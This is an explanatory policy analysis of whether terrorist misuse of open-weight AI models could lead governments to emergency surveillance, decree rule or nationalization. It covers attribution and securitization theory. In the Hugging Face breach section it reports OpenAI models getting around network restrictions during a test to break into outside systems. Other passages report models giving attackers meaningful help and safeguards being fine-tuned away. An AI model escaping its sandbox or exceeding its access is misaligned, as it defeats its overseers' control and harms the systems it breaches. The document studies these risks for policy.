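# Misuse crises from open-weight AI models as triggers for emergency centralization of control

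## The claim and the terms it uses

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control. The developer publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training and which determine how it turns an input into an output. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all released models this way. People defend the practice on several grounds, including the political argument that no single government or company can monopolise capable AI if many people have it.

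According to a less familiar argument, publishing model weights is meant to spread power but can instead concentrate it. In this scenario, someone eventually uses a published model in an attack serious enough to dominate national politics. The public and its leaders blame the open release, decide that ordinary law cannot cope, and accept mass surveillance, rule by emergency decree or state control of the AI industry. These new powers remain in place after the danger recedes.

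A misuse crisis is a deliberate harmful act, large enough to dominate national politics, that the public attributes, rightly or wrongly, to the use of AI. Emergency centralization is a rapid transfer of authority over AI, information or people to a central executive, with a crisis as the justification. No attack attributed to an open-weight model appears to have reached the scale of a misuse crisis by early December 2026, so the argument linking such crises to emergency centralization is a forecast. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) saw no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but warned against treating that absence as evidence of safety.

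### Five links, each of which can fail

The forecast comes true only if five things happen in turn:

1. A developer releases the weights of a capable model.
2. Someone uses that model in a major attack.
3. Officials, the press or the public blame the attack on open weights.
4. Leaders and the public accept that normal rules no longer suffice.
5. The powers that the government takes outlast the danger.

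Release is the best established of these, since it has already happened many times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. The future supply of open-weight models is less certain, because much of the open competition to American companies comes from Chinese developers, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable.

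An attack requires more than a model. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, notes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that anyone planning a biological, chemical or nuclear attack must also obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it, all without detection. In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, though perhaps not at first.

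The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use them or trace misuse to its source. Investigators might therefore never learn which model an attacker used. The public might then overlook the role of open weights, or blame them without proof. It might also blame a closed-model company, or the intelligence service that failed to detect the plot.

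Even when an attack is correctly attributed, a government can stay within normal politics by prosecuting the crime and tightening a few rules. Leaders may attempt securitization, the process by which an issue comes to justify measures outside normal politics, but their audiences may refuse to accept it. If a government does gain extraordinary powers, a legislature can let them lapse or a court can strike them down.

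The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first link, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the fifth. Suppose, for illustration, that release is certain and each of the other four links has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have held. The whole chain then has about a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent a link, the figure falls to about 6 per cent, so the outcome can be unlikely even if every step is plausible. The links are also correlated. A very deadly attack would make blame, alarm and lasting powers all more likely, so small incidents are a poor guide to what a large one would set off. The product does not measure the total risk of emergency centralization, because an attack with a closed model, or with no AI at all, could produce the same powers, and only the risk that open weights add counts against them.

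### Open weights, closed weights and the missing recall button

A closed model is one that users can reach only through the developer's own service, usually a website or a programming interface. The developer keeps the weights and can log requests, limit them or cut a customer off. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes what changes when a developer publishes the weights. Users can customise the model, which includes training its safeguards away. The developer can no longer control users or see what they do. Users can also run the model on their own or rented computers without sharing any data with the developer, which keeps both a hospital's records and an attacker's plans private.

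"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Open source traditionally means that the code and data are public too, so that others can reproduce the work. Özcan and colleagues observe that many supposedly open AI releases withhold the training data or the full code. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and repurpose a model. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

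Release is irreversible because deleting the weights file from a public site does not delete the copies on other people's disks. Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that passes data directly between users so that no one party controls the distribution. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A publisher that discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model can only issue a warning, whereas a company could withdraw a closed model the same day.

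The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the largest models require substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the added misuse risk among well-resourced actors. Large or heavily used models also tend to run in commercial data centres, where NTIA suggests legal demands have more effect. So a government that cannot retrieve a model's weights could still control computers, cloud services and people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is an extreme version of this reasoning, in which some technologies could make near-total surveillance necessary for survival.

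### Why diffusion looks like protection

Diffusion is the spread of AI capability to many independent users, in this debate mainly through open weights. The commercial case for diffusion starts from the market's concentration in a few suppliers. Three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of the AI that US enterprises use in production through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose writer works for the AI company Reflection. NTIA also listed loosening a few large developers' hold on the market as one of the benefits of open models.

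In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) makes the political case for open models from experience at the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. A dissident who plans a protest with a closed model leaves a record on a company's servers, where a government can request it or a spy can steal it. Running a model on a laptop avoids creating that record. Gladstein concedes that local AI is at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. More than 150 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, also signed a letter supporting open models in 2026.

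*All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI systems with the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, large and expensive machines that much of the public feared until hobbyists built the personal computer and put the technology in private hands. Barak sees America's weakness in open-weight AI and the growing restrictions on closed models as signs that a similar outcome is less likely for AI.

The five-link argument is consistent with these benefits. Gladstein's dissident gains protection against the state as it is now, while the argument concerns what the state might become after an attack. Under the argument, open release also carries a delayed political harm, which has to be weighed against the objection that restricting release concentrates power too, and does so immediately.

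### Three outcomes that often run together

Surveillance, emergency rule and nationalization are different things, and different people would gain from each, but writers who warn of an authoritarian turn after an AI disaster tend to mention them together.

In mass surveillance, the state watches the whole population in the hope of catching a rare attacker. This gives more power to police and intelligence agencies, and to whoever directs them. A legislature can authorise it by an ordinary vote, without an emergency. The legal limits may also be weak. Barak's essay points out that the laws meant to restrain government were not written to deal with AI's ability to monitor people or de-anonymise data.

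Emergency executive rule moves authority from the legislature and the courts to a president or prime minister, who acts under powers that the law reserves for emergencies. This can happen without any new surveillance. Barak thinks the legislature and the courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive, which would leave them badly placed to resist. Barak also worries about governments pursuing their opponents with AI agents, which would not leak or resign as human officials sometimes do.

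Nationalization means that the state owns AI companies or commands them directly. Buying from a company, regulating it or holding a minority stake in it does not count. Nationalization benefits the ministry or military service that ends up running the laboratories, at the expense of shareholders, managers and customers who relied on competition between suppliers. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, listed several US steps under way or under discussion in June 2026: an executive order on reviewing AI models, possible government shares in the leading laboratories, and a bar on foreign nationals using Anthropic's most advanced models. Shares would give the state a financial interest without necessarily giving it command. The bar on foreign users is closer to centralization, because officials decided who could use a model.

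Ordinary safety regulation is none of these three forms of centralization. SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, for example, require large AI developers to disclose safety information. Dario Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law lets an agency monitor private lives, suspends a court's jurisdiction, or takes laboratories out of private ownership. NTIA's 2024 recommendations were similarly restrained. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to particular models.

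Even a ban on releasing a particular model can be ordinary regulation if the legislature has authorised it, the courts can review it, and it addresses a specific danger. Barak draws a similar line between narrow measures against measurable risks and broad restrictions based on hypothetical ones. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei treated public-safety regulation and the balance of power between state and society as separate policy areas.

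### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023) argues that AI and synthetic biology will get cheaper and spread, as nearly every important technology does, and will give more people the means to cause a catastrophe. It predicts that some governments will respond with intrusive surveillance to slow the spread. It also argues that giving up the technologies would not avoid disaster, because stagnant societies tend to collapse. Suleyman calls the choice between "openness-induced catastrophe" and "techno-authoritarian dystopia" the dilemma. He sees a narrow path between the two that becomes harder to keep to as the technology grows cheaper and more powerful.

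Suleyman's argument is broader than the five-link argument and in one respect more pessimistic, because in his account governments react to the *possibility* of catastrophe, so surveillance could arrive without an attack or anyone to blame. The book also covers every route by which technology spreads, not only published weights, and considers a wave of bans and moratoriums an equally plausible reaction. In their review *AI's Wave*, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) found his case that such technology resists containment compelling, but called many of his remedies naive.

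Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions through the misuse of biology, but that overreaction to that risk could lead to an "autocratic surveillance state". In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he bets that biological attacks will not happen the moment they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one over a few years. Some suspicion of motive is fair, because Anthropic sells closed models and Gladstein accuses the top American AI companies of opposing open ones. That suspicion does not fit every case, since Suleyman's employer signed the letter in favour of open weights.

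The most concrete recent forecast concerns AI-assisted terrorism in general. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense in September 2026, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues that AI companies worry too much about weapons of mass destruction and too little about guns and bombs. Many terrorist attacks fail because of incompetence and poor logistics, and AI advice can remedy both. Brobst predicts that a major AI-enabled attack would increase public anxiety about the spread of the technology and make "heavy-handed regulations" more likely. He lists four possibilities: direct regulation of safety filters, mandated data collection and surveillance, export controls, and restrictions on distributing models.

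Of these, only mandated surveillance is among the three outcomes above. The rest could be ordinary regulation, though unwelcome to the companies. Brobst names a chatbot in two attacks, the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 and a Canadian school shooting of February 2026. ChatGPT, a closed model, was involved in the first and allegedly in the second. The harm Brobst fears from a crackdown is that American AI would fall behind China's. The commentary thus gives some support to the fourth link, the political reaction, but Brobst does not forecast how long the new measures would last.

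## What open-weight models add to the risk of a major attack, and how blame is assigned

*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the cell behind the November 2025 bombing at Delhi's Red Fort used ChatGPT, as the Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber did. These cases show that people planning violence consult AI, but they provide little evidence about open weights, because the attackers didn't need a model whose weights were published. Releasing a model's weights contributes to an attack only if the attack would otherwise have failed, done less harm or never happened.

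Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, compared with what the attacker could do without the model. Uplift depends heavily on what the model is compared with. An open-weight model may give a bomb-maker far more information than a search engine would, but no more than a closed chatbot would. The main misuse tests use public sources as the baseline, or no baseline at all, so they measure the danger added by AI in general, only part of which comes from open release.

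### What the misuse tests found

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, released the first results of a counter-terrorism benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests that someone preparing an attack might make. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help, which the organisation defines as more than a competent person could gather from public sources in a comparable time. The models refused 57 per cent of the requests outright, and in another 15 per cent of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information.

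Each request in the test was a single question, with no second attempt after a refusal, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had catalogued. The organisation therefore treats its figures as a lower bound. But the figures measure only how readily the models help, not how likely that help is to lead to a completed attack.

The safety scores of open and closed models overlapped. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, followed closely by China's MiniMax. The sample included only four closed models, so this comparison is weak evidence. The result was clearer for two models whose safety training had already been removed, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. A good score for an open-weight model therefore applies only to the version its developer published. An attacker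 can choose an altered copy instead, and this part of the risk is specific to open weights.

By October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. That rule is defensible, since an attacker may need only one answer, but it makes the failure rate a poor measure of how helpful the typical model is.

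Closed AI services can also give users attack plans. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested common AI platforms and obtained viable attack plans from them, according to its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) identifies the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid.

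This finding weakens the case against open weights in one way, since a published model adds less risk if a closed chatbot will already produce such a plan. But companies can still repair their closed services, and as those services get better at refusing, open-weight models add more risk because people who are refused can use them instead.

Terrorists already use AI. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they had begun using AI years ago. Tech Against Terrorism's tally of real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant stood at more than 30 cases in 2026, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The tally cannot show how many of the victims would have lived if the attackers had only had a search engine.

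### Cyberattacks: a weaker model in skilled hands

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before Moonshot published its weights. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The US models gained full control of the target system, the most serious kind of success, on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the most capable US models reached 28.5.

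Many people regarded Kimi K3 as China's most powerful model at the time, so the gap is reassuring about July 2026 but less so about later years. If cyber ability follows the pattern of other benchmarks, where open-weight models trail by less than a year, someone will eventually release an open-weight model with the abilities that only closed models had in that test. By then, defenders would have had time to find and repair flaws using the stronger closed models, which is the main benefit of the delay.

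Skilled attackers may not need the best model. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development (Bloomberg, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, August 2026). The groups used DeepSeek and other open models, though the researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails" (quoted in Lee, *Dark models*, 2026).

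The doubling is large, but it comes from one firm's before-and-after count, and a state can order more attacks for reasons unrelated to software. Large hacking campaigns also evidently do not depend on AI. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group that used tools built by human engineers to scan American government targets from 2018 to June 2026. The US Justice Department says the group's targets included NASA and the Senate.

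The activity described in the August reports did not necessarily depend on open release. A hacking group that works for the Chinese state could presumably get access to a Chinese model even if the developer had never published it. Open weights probably matter more to criminals and small militant groups without government backing, which the August reports do not cover. The activity was also mostly espionage, which rarely frightens the public the way a blackout or a bombing does.

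### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Few people have tried to estimate how much open release itself adds to the risk of a major attack. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did so soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said that it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that openly releasing models that did have this ability would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, though he stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

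An expected number of deaths is an average over possible outcomes, and here nearly all of it comes from outcomes that probably will not happen. Greenblatt takes COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, as the model for a lethal pandemic. He thinks that open-weight models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives:

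0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

That is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000 from pandemics of exactly COVID's size, the added chance would have to be about one in 300. The difference could also come from much worse pandemics, since Greenblatt notes that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total. He adds that one attack could inspire others. He does not say how much each of these factors contributes, so the 100,000 is best taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

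Greenblatt's estimate depends as much on its baseline as on the multiplication. It compares a world with such open-weight models to one where nobody publishes them and closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If those safeguards sometimes fail, some of the 100,000 deaths would occur without any open release, and open weights would add fewer. The GAO's results, which concern bombings and attacks on the grid, give some reason to doubt the safeguards, although companies may be more careful with biology.

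One reader of the post thought Greenblatt's estimate of 0.1 per cent too low and asked how he had arrived at it. Another thought it too high and pointed to a contest in which the security writer Bruce Schneier had collected many ideas for cheap and very damaging attacks. Terrorists have not carried out that kind of attack, which suggests that few of them want to maximise damage. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are scarce and that this lowers the risk a great deal, but he replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability as small as his.

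He made the estimate about a year and a half ago, and it assumed a level of ability he was not sure any model had reached. He thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, would reach it if someone drew out the model's full abilities. Open-weight models have improved considerably since then. The lack of an engineered pandemic since the estimate is almost no evidence against it, because an added risk of between one in 1,000 and one in 300 a year would lead to no pandemic in nearly every year. Over a decade, that risk would add up to roughly 1 to 3 per cent.

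Greenblatt also thought that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability, and that filtering dangerous virology out of a model's training data might cut it by half or two-thirds. He did not consider the death toll a decisive reason against publishing such models, because he thought they would probably reduce larger risks from AI by more than they added.

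A crisis triggered by an engineered pandemic is therefore unlikely in any given year, but its political effects would probably be enormous. Greenblatt worries that heavy media coverage of early incidents could lead people to copy AI-assisted bioterrorism, as they copy mass shootings in the United States. If so, loudly blaming AI for one attack could help cause another.

### Forecasts of the first major attack

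In October 2026, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, and several colleagues examined how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. Their paper, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. In an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defined a major event as one that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. He and his colleagues took these thresholds from existing laws on frontier AI.

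Casper expects the danger to come from biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, where companies and government institutes already look for it. He thinks the model involved will probably be either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. This forecast supports the view that safeguards matter, but it gives no reason to think that open-weight models are more likely to be involved than poorly safeguarded closed ones.

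Terrorism researchers tend to expect a less dramatic effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in July 2026, predicts change that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups are usually cautious about new technology because a failed experiment can expose the whole network. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Attackers also fail because they panic, lack experience or cannot organise the logistics, and AI does not remove those problems. A biological attack would also require materials, equipment and laboratory skills learned through practice. The brief therefore predicts a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers.

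*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (May 2026) similarly finds that many of the feared threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Broekaret and Clarke, who studied the Islamic State's use of technology for the Hudson Institute, also call for a sober view of the threat, but they single out open-source models as a problem that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook.

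Their exception is sensible, because an open-weight model fits the terrorists' preferences rather well. It costs nothing to download and can run on fairly simple equipment. Fishman (2026), who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, builds on this point in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*. He thinks open models will mostly help small groups carry out targeted attacks from a distance, probably with drones, and that such attacks will likely happen within a few years. He declares a commercial interest, since his company sells safety services to AI firms.

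A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as a product:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning is likely to raise both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. They call greater severity only a "realistic possibility", because the physical obstacles to an attack remain. On the British intelligence scale they use, "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent, and "realistic possibility" roughly 40 to 50 per cent. These are the probabilities of any increase at all, and Kempkey and colleagues warn against inferring a large one. The judgments also assume that capable models reach groups planning attacks, through open release or otherwise.

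Sceptics and those who are worried mostly agree that there will be more attempted attacks and that the attempts will be somewhat more competent. They disagree about how severe the attacks will be. An attack would probably have to be severe to cause a crisis that dominates national politics, but it may not have to be as severe as the Belfer thresholds suggest, because people react to who or what they think is behind an attack as well as to the number of dead.

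### What it means to blame a model

Attribution is the finding, or the public belief, that a particular actor or tool was responsible for an attack. When people attribute an attack to an open-weight model, they may mean any of three things:

- Someone used a model in the attack.
- The model made the difference, because without it the attack would have failed or done less harm.
- Open release made the difference, because the attacker could not have got the same help from a closed model or from another model already in circulation.

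To show that an attacker used a model, investigators need a chat record or a file on a seized computer. To show that the model made the difference, they must judge what the attacker already knew and could have learned elsewhere. Neither finding is a reason to blame the decision to publish the model. That requires showing that open release made the difference, which is by far the hardest to prove because investigators must also judge what closed services would have refused at the time and whether anyone would have noticed the request.

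The Delhi bombing illustrates how limited the evidence is. According to CSIS, the Indian charge sheet reportedly states that the principal accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making a device. That is good evidence that the chatbot was used, but it leaves unclear whether it mattered more than the videos, or whether the cell would have managed without either. Open release played no part in the bombing.

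A locally run model leaves no logs with its developer, so if the attacker's machine is lost or encrypted, investigators may find no record of the model's use. The public record therefore probably overrepresents closed models. ChatGPT may appear in so many cases partly because it is popular and partly because its developer keeps logs, while attackers' use of open-weight models may have gone unnoticed. This makes the shortage of proven open-weight cases weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

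In early July 2026, attackers used up to eight AI agents over four days against Taiwanese government systems. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Lee's account of an investigation by the Israeli security firm Dream. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source. Dream established that the attackers had built their tool from open-source software for running agents but could not determine which model it used, so the intrusion cannot be reliably counted as misuse of either an open-weight or a closed model.

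When evidence is lost, people can also assume too much. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, on 26 May 2026. As such models become common, the police will find them on the computers of people who never asked them about violence. A headline that an attacker "had an uncensored AI on his laptop" could be accurate even if the AI had no role in the attack. In the days after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, amateur investigators online falsely named a student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect, and the claim spread from social media into the press. CSIS expects AI-generated images and video to worsen this kind of confusion, and warns that false stories can provoke political overreaction.

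### The anthrax letters

The United States has already suffered a frightening attack from an unknown source. In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and members of Congress. Five people died. The letters carried slogans that pointed to Islamist terrorists, and some officials and commentators suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. ABC News wrongly reported that tests had found an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme.

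The FBI took almost seven years to trace the spores to a US Army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. During that time it pursued the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, to whom the government later paid a settlement. In 2008 it named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the laboratory, as the culprit, but he had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went before a jury. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from, and some people still doubt the case against Ivins.

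By then it was far too late to undo the political effects, because governments respond to whoever people believe is to blame at the time. In the weeks when nobody knew who had sent them, the letters had strongly influenced how President Bush and his war cabinet thought about the danger of terrorists with unconventional weapons, even though they killed far fewer than 50 people.

An AI model used to help plan an attack could be harder to trace than a physical material such as anthrax. The FBI could compare the anthrax's genetic lineage with laboratory samples, but a language model's advice leaves no such evidence in the powder, the bomb or the wreckage. In a cyberattack, the malicious code may survive, but it does not necessarily identify the model, as the Taiwanese case shows.

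The case is an imperfect match for open weights, because the person the FBI blamed was an insider at a closed government facility. If anything, it shows how the public can blame a foreign enemy or an uncontrolled technology when the source is an institution it trusts. A government that blamed published Chinese models for an attack planned with an American company's service would restrict the wrong thing and leave the actual weakness in place.

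### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, got around the restrictions on their network access and reached the internet (Wei, 2026, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*). OpenAI admitted the breach. It was an accident rather than misuse, because no human attacker directed it, but it shows how an attack can be attributed when the evidence survives.

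In this case, models were involved in the attack and made the difference, because they carried out the intrusion themselves. Open release played no part. OpenAI could acknowledge the breach because it was running the test. If a stranger had run an open-weight model on rented computers, no company would have been able to do that. The US government was already treating Chinese open models as a security threat, so suspicion could easily have fallen on one of them.

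The breach was one of many. According to Pazzanese, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia during 2026. If incidents like these made the public fear AI, people would have little reason to fear open-weight models in particular.

Wei draws a stronger conclusion in favor of open models. When Hugging Face's engineers turned to AI for help, several leading closed systems were reportedly no help, because their security rules could not distinguish the victim of an attack from the attacker. The engineers then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own machines. Wei is a former chief correspondent for China's state broadcaster, and the article is an opinion piece, so its praise for a Chinese model calls for some caution. The headline credits the model with stopping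 the attack, but in the text Wei claims only that it helped analyse the attack, trace abnormal behaviour and support the response. The open model was apparently useful when closed ones were not, but it remains unproven whether the engineers would have contained the breach without it.

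## How a threat is turned into an emergency: securitization theory

Before a government can gain new powers from an attack blamed on open-weight models, someone in authority has to persuade other people that ordinary law cannot cope, and those people can refuse. The main academic account of this persuasion is securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call them and their colleagues the Copenhagen School, after the city's peace research institute.

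In the 1990s, many academics wanted to widen the study of security beyond armies to include poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen School worried that this would encourage states to respond to more problems with emergency measures, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde therefore kept the traditional link between security and survival, but studied how people come to treat something as a threat to survival rather than which threats were serious.

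In securitization theory, an issue can be outside politics, part of normal politics or securitized. Until a few years ago, few people outside research were interested in the publication of model weights. It is now a normal political issue, with lobbyists, open letters and proposed rules. It would become securitized if people accepted that it endangered something vital and that the government could set aside the usual rules to stop it.

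### The speech and its audience

A securitizing actor is whoever declares the threat, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general. The referent object is what the actor says must survive. It is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem. The audience is the group whose agreement the actor needs before taking unusual measures.

The declaration is a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words that change a situation as well as describe it, such as "I do" at a wedding. Stritzel (2007) points out that the Copenhagen School also relies on three conditions that make success more likely:

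- The speech follows a familiar plot: survival is at stake, the time to act is running out, and the speaker knows a way out.
- The speaker holds a position that gives the audience a reason to believe the warning.
- The supposed threat has features that people already associate with danger, as tanks and polluted water do.

A declaration is a securitizing move, and it becomes a securitization only when the relevant audience accepts it. That acceptance does not depend closely on the number of deaths. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, according to Critical Legal Thinking, but most people treat road deaths as a fact of life. Since 2001, governments have used terrorism to justify war, large-scale surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

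The founders were less clear about whether anything has to happen after the audience agrees. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, found that one passage in the 1998 book lists emergency action and rule-breaking among the components of securitization, while another requires only that the actor argue the threat well enough to legitimize such action. The audience's acceptance alone would complete the fourth link of the argument about open weights, but emergency centralization also requires a transfer of authority.

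### What later scholars changed

The audience was the least developed part of the original theory, and Wæver has agreed that the term needed a better definition. Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that a warning succeeds only if it fits what the audience already fears and what is happening around it. Its success also depends on how much power the speaker and listeners have over each other. The same presidential warning about downloaded models would persuade more people in the week after an attack than in a quiet year.

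There is usually more than one audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka's survey of the field, *‘Securitization’ revisited*, describes four settings distinguished by Mark Salter (popular, elite, technocratic and scientific), in which people expect different kinds of argument. It also recommends looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent lets the government act. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public on invading Iraq, but Parliament's agreement was enough.

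Didier Bigo and others in the Paris School revised the theory more radically. Bigo studied how police, border and intelligence officials create security through routine work, such as building databases, drawing up risk profiles and sharing information across agencies. Officials can do much of this without a dramatic speech or a vote. In a survey of European security studies, Croft lists the approach of Bigo and Jef Huysmans as a separate theory of "insecuritization". Balzacq and colleagues agree that it is more than a branch of securitization theory, but warn against taking the labels too seriously because scholars on each side borrow from the other.

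Rita Floyd tried to bring the theory closer to how democracies work, since their leaders rarely suspend the law outright. She therefore calls a measure exceptional if a legislature passes a new law to deal with the threat, if the government gains emergency powers, or if officials use existing security powers on a new kind of problem. She also drops the requirement that an audience consent. In her version, a securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat, the authorities change their behaviour, and they justify the change by citing that threat.

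In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Floyd later adapted just war theory to set out when securitization is morally right. The threat must be real, not just sincerely believed in. What is being protected must be worth protecting, and the actor must intend to protect it. The measures must be expected to do more good than harm and to have a better chance of success than milder ones, and they must end once the threat has passed.

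Wæver is more suspicious of emergencies. He prefers "desecuritization", returning an issue to normal politics, where opponents can argue and compromise. His model was détente, when East and West gradually stopped treating every contact as a danger. Some scholars reply that a problem such as climate change is so grave that only treating it as an emergency will mobilise enough resources. Anyone who accepts Greenblatt's estimated death toll from open-weight models could make the same argument about AI.

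### A hypothetical attack on hospitals

Suppose that malicious software shuts down forty American hospitals for nine days in winter. Ambulances have to take patients to other counties, and some die on the way. The FBI seizes a server and finds a modified copy of an open-weight model and a log showing that the model wrote code the attackers had failed to write themselves.

The president speaks on television that evening, with the health secretary and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The president could say that the patients of forty hospitals are in danger, but that would mainly justify a criminal investigation and better backup systems. To justify more, the president has to say that the whole health system, or the nation itself, is at risk.

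The speaker then follows the familiar plot, warning that the next attack could close every emergency room in the country. The speaker adds that more people download the model every day, that nobody can take the copies back, and that only emergency powers over computers and downloads can prevent a catastrophe.

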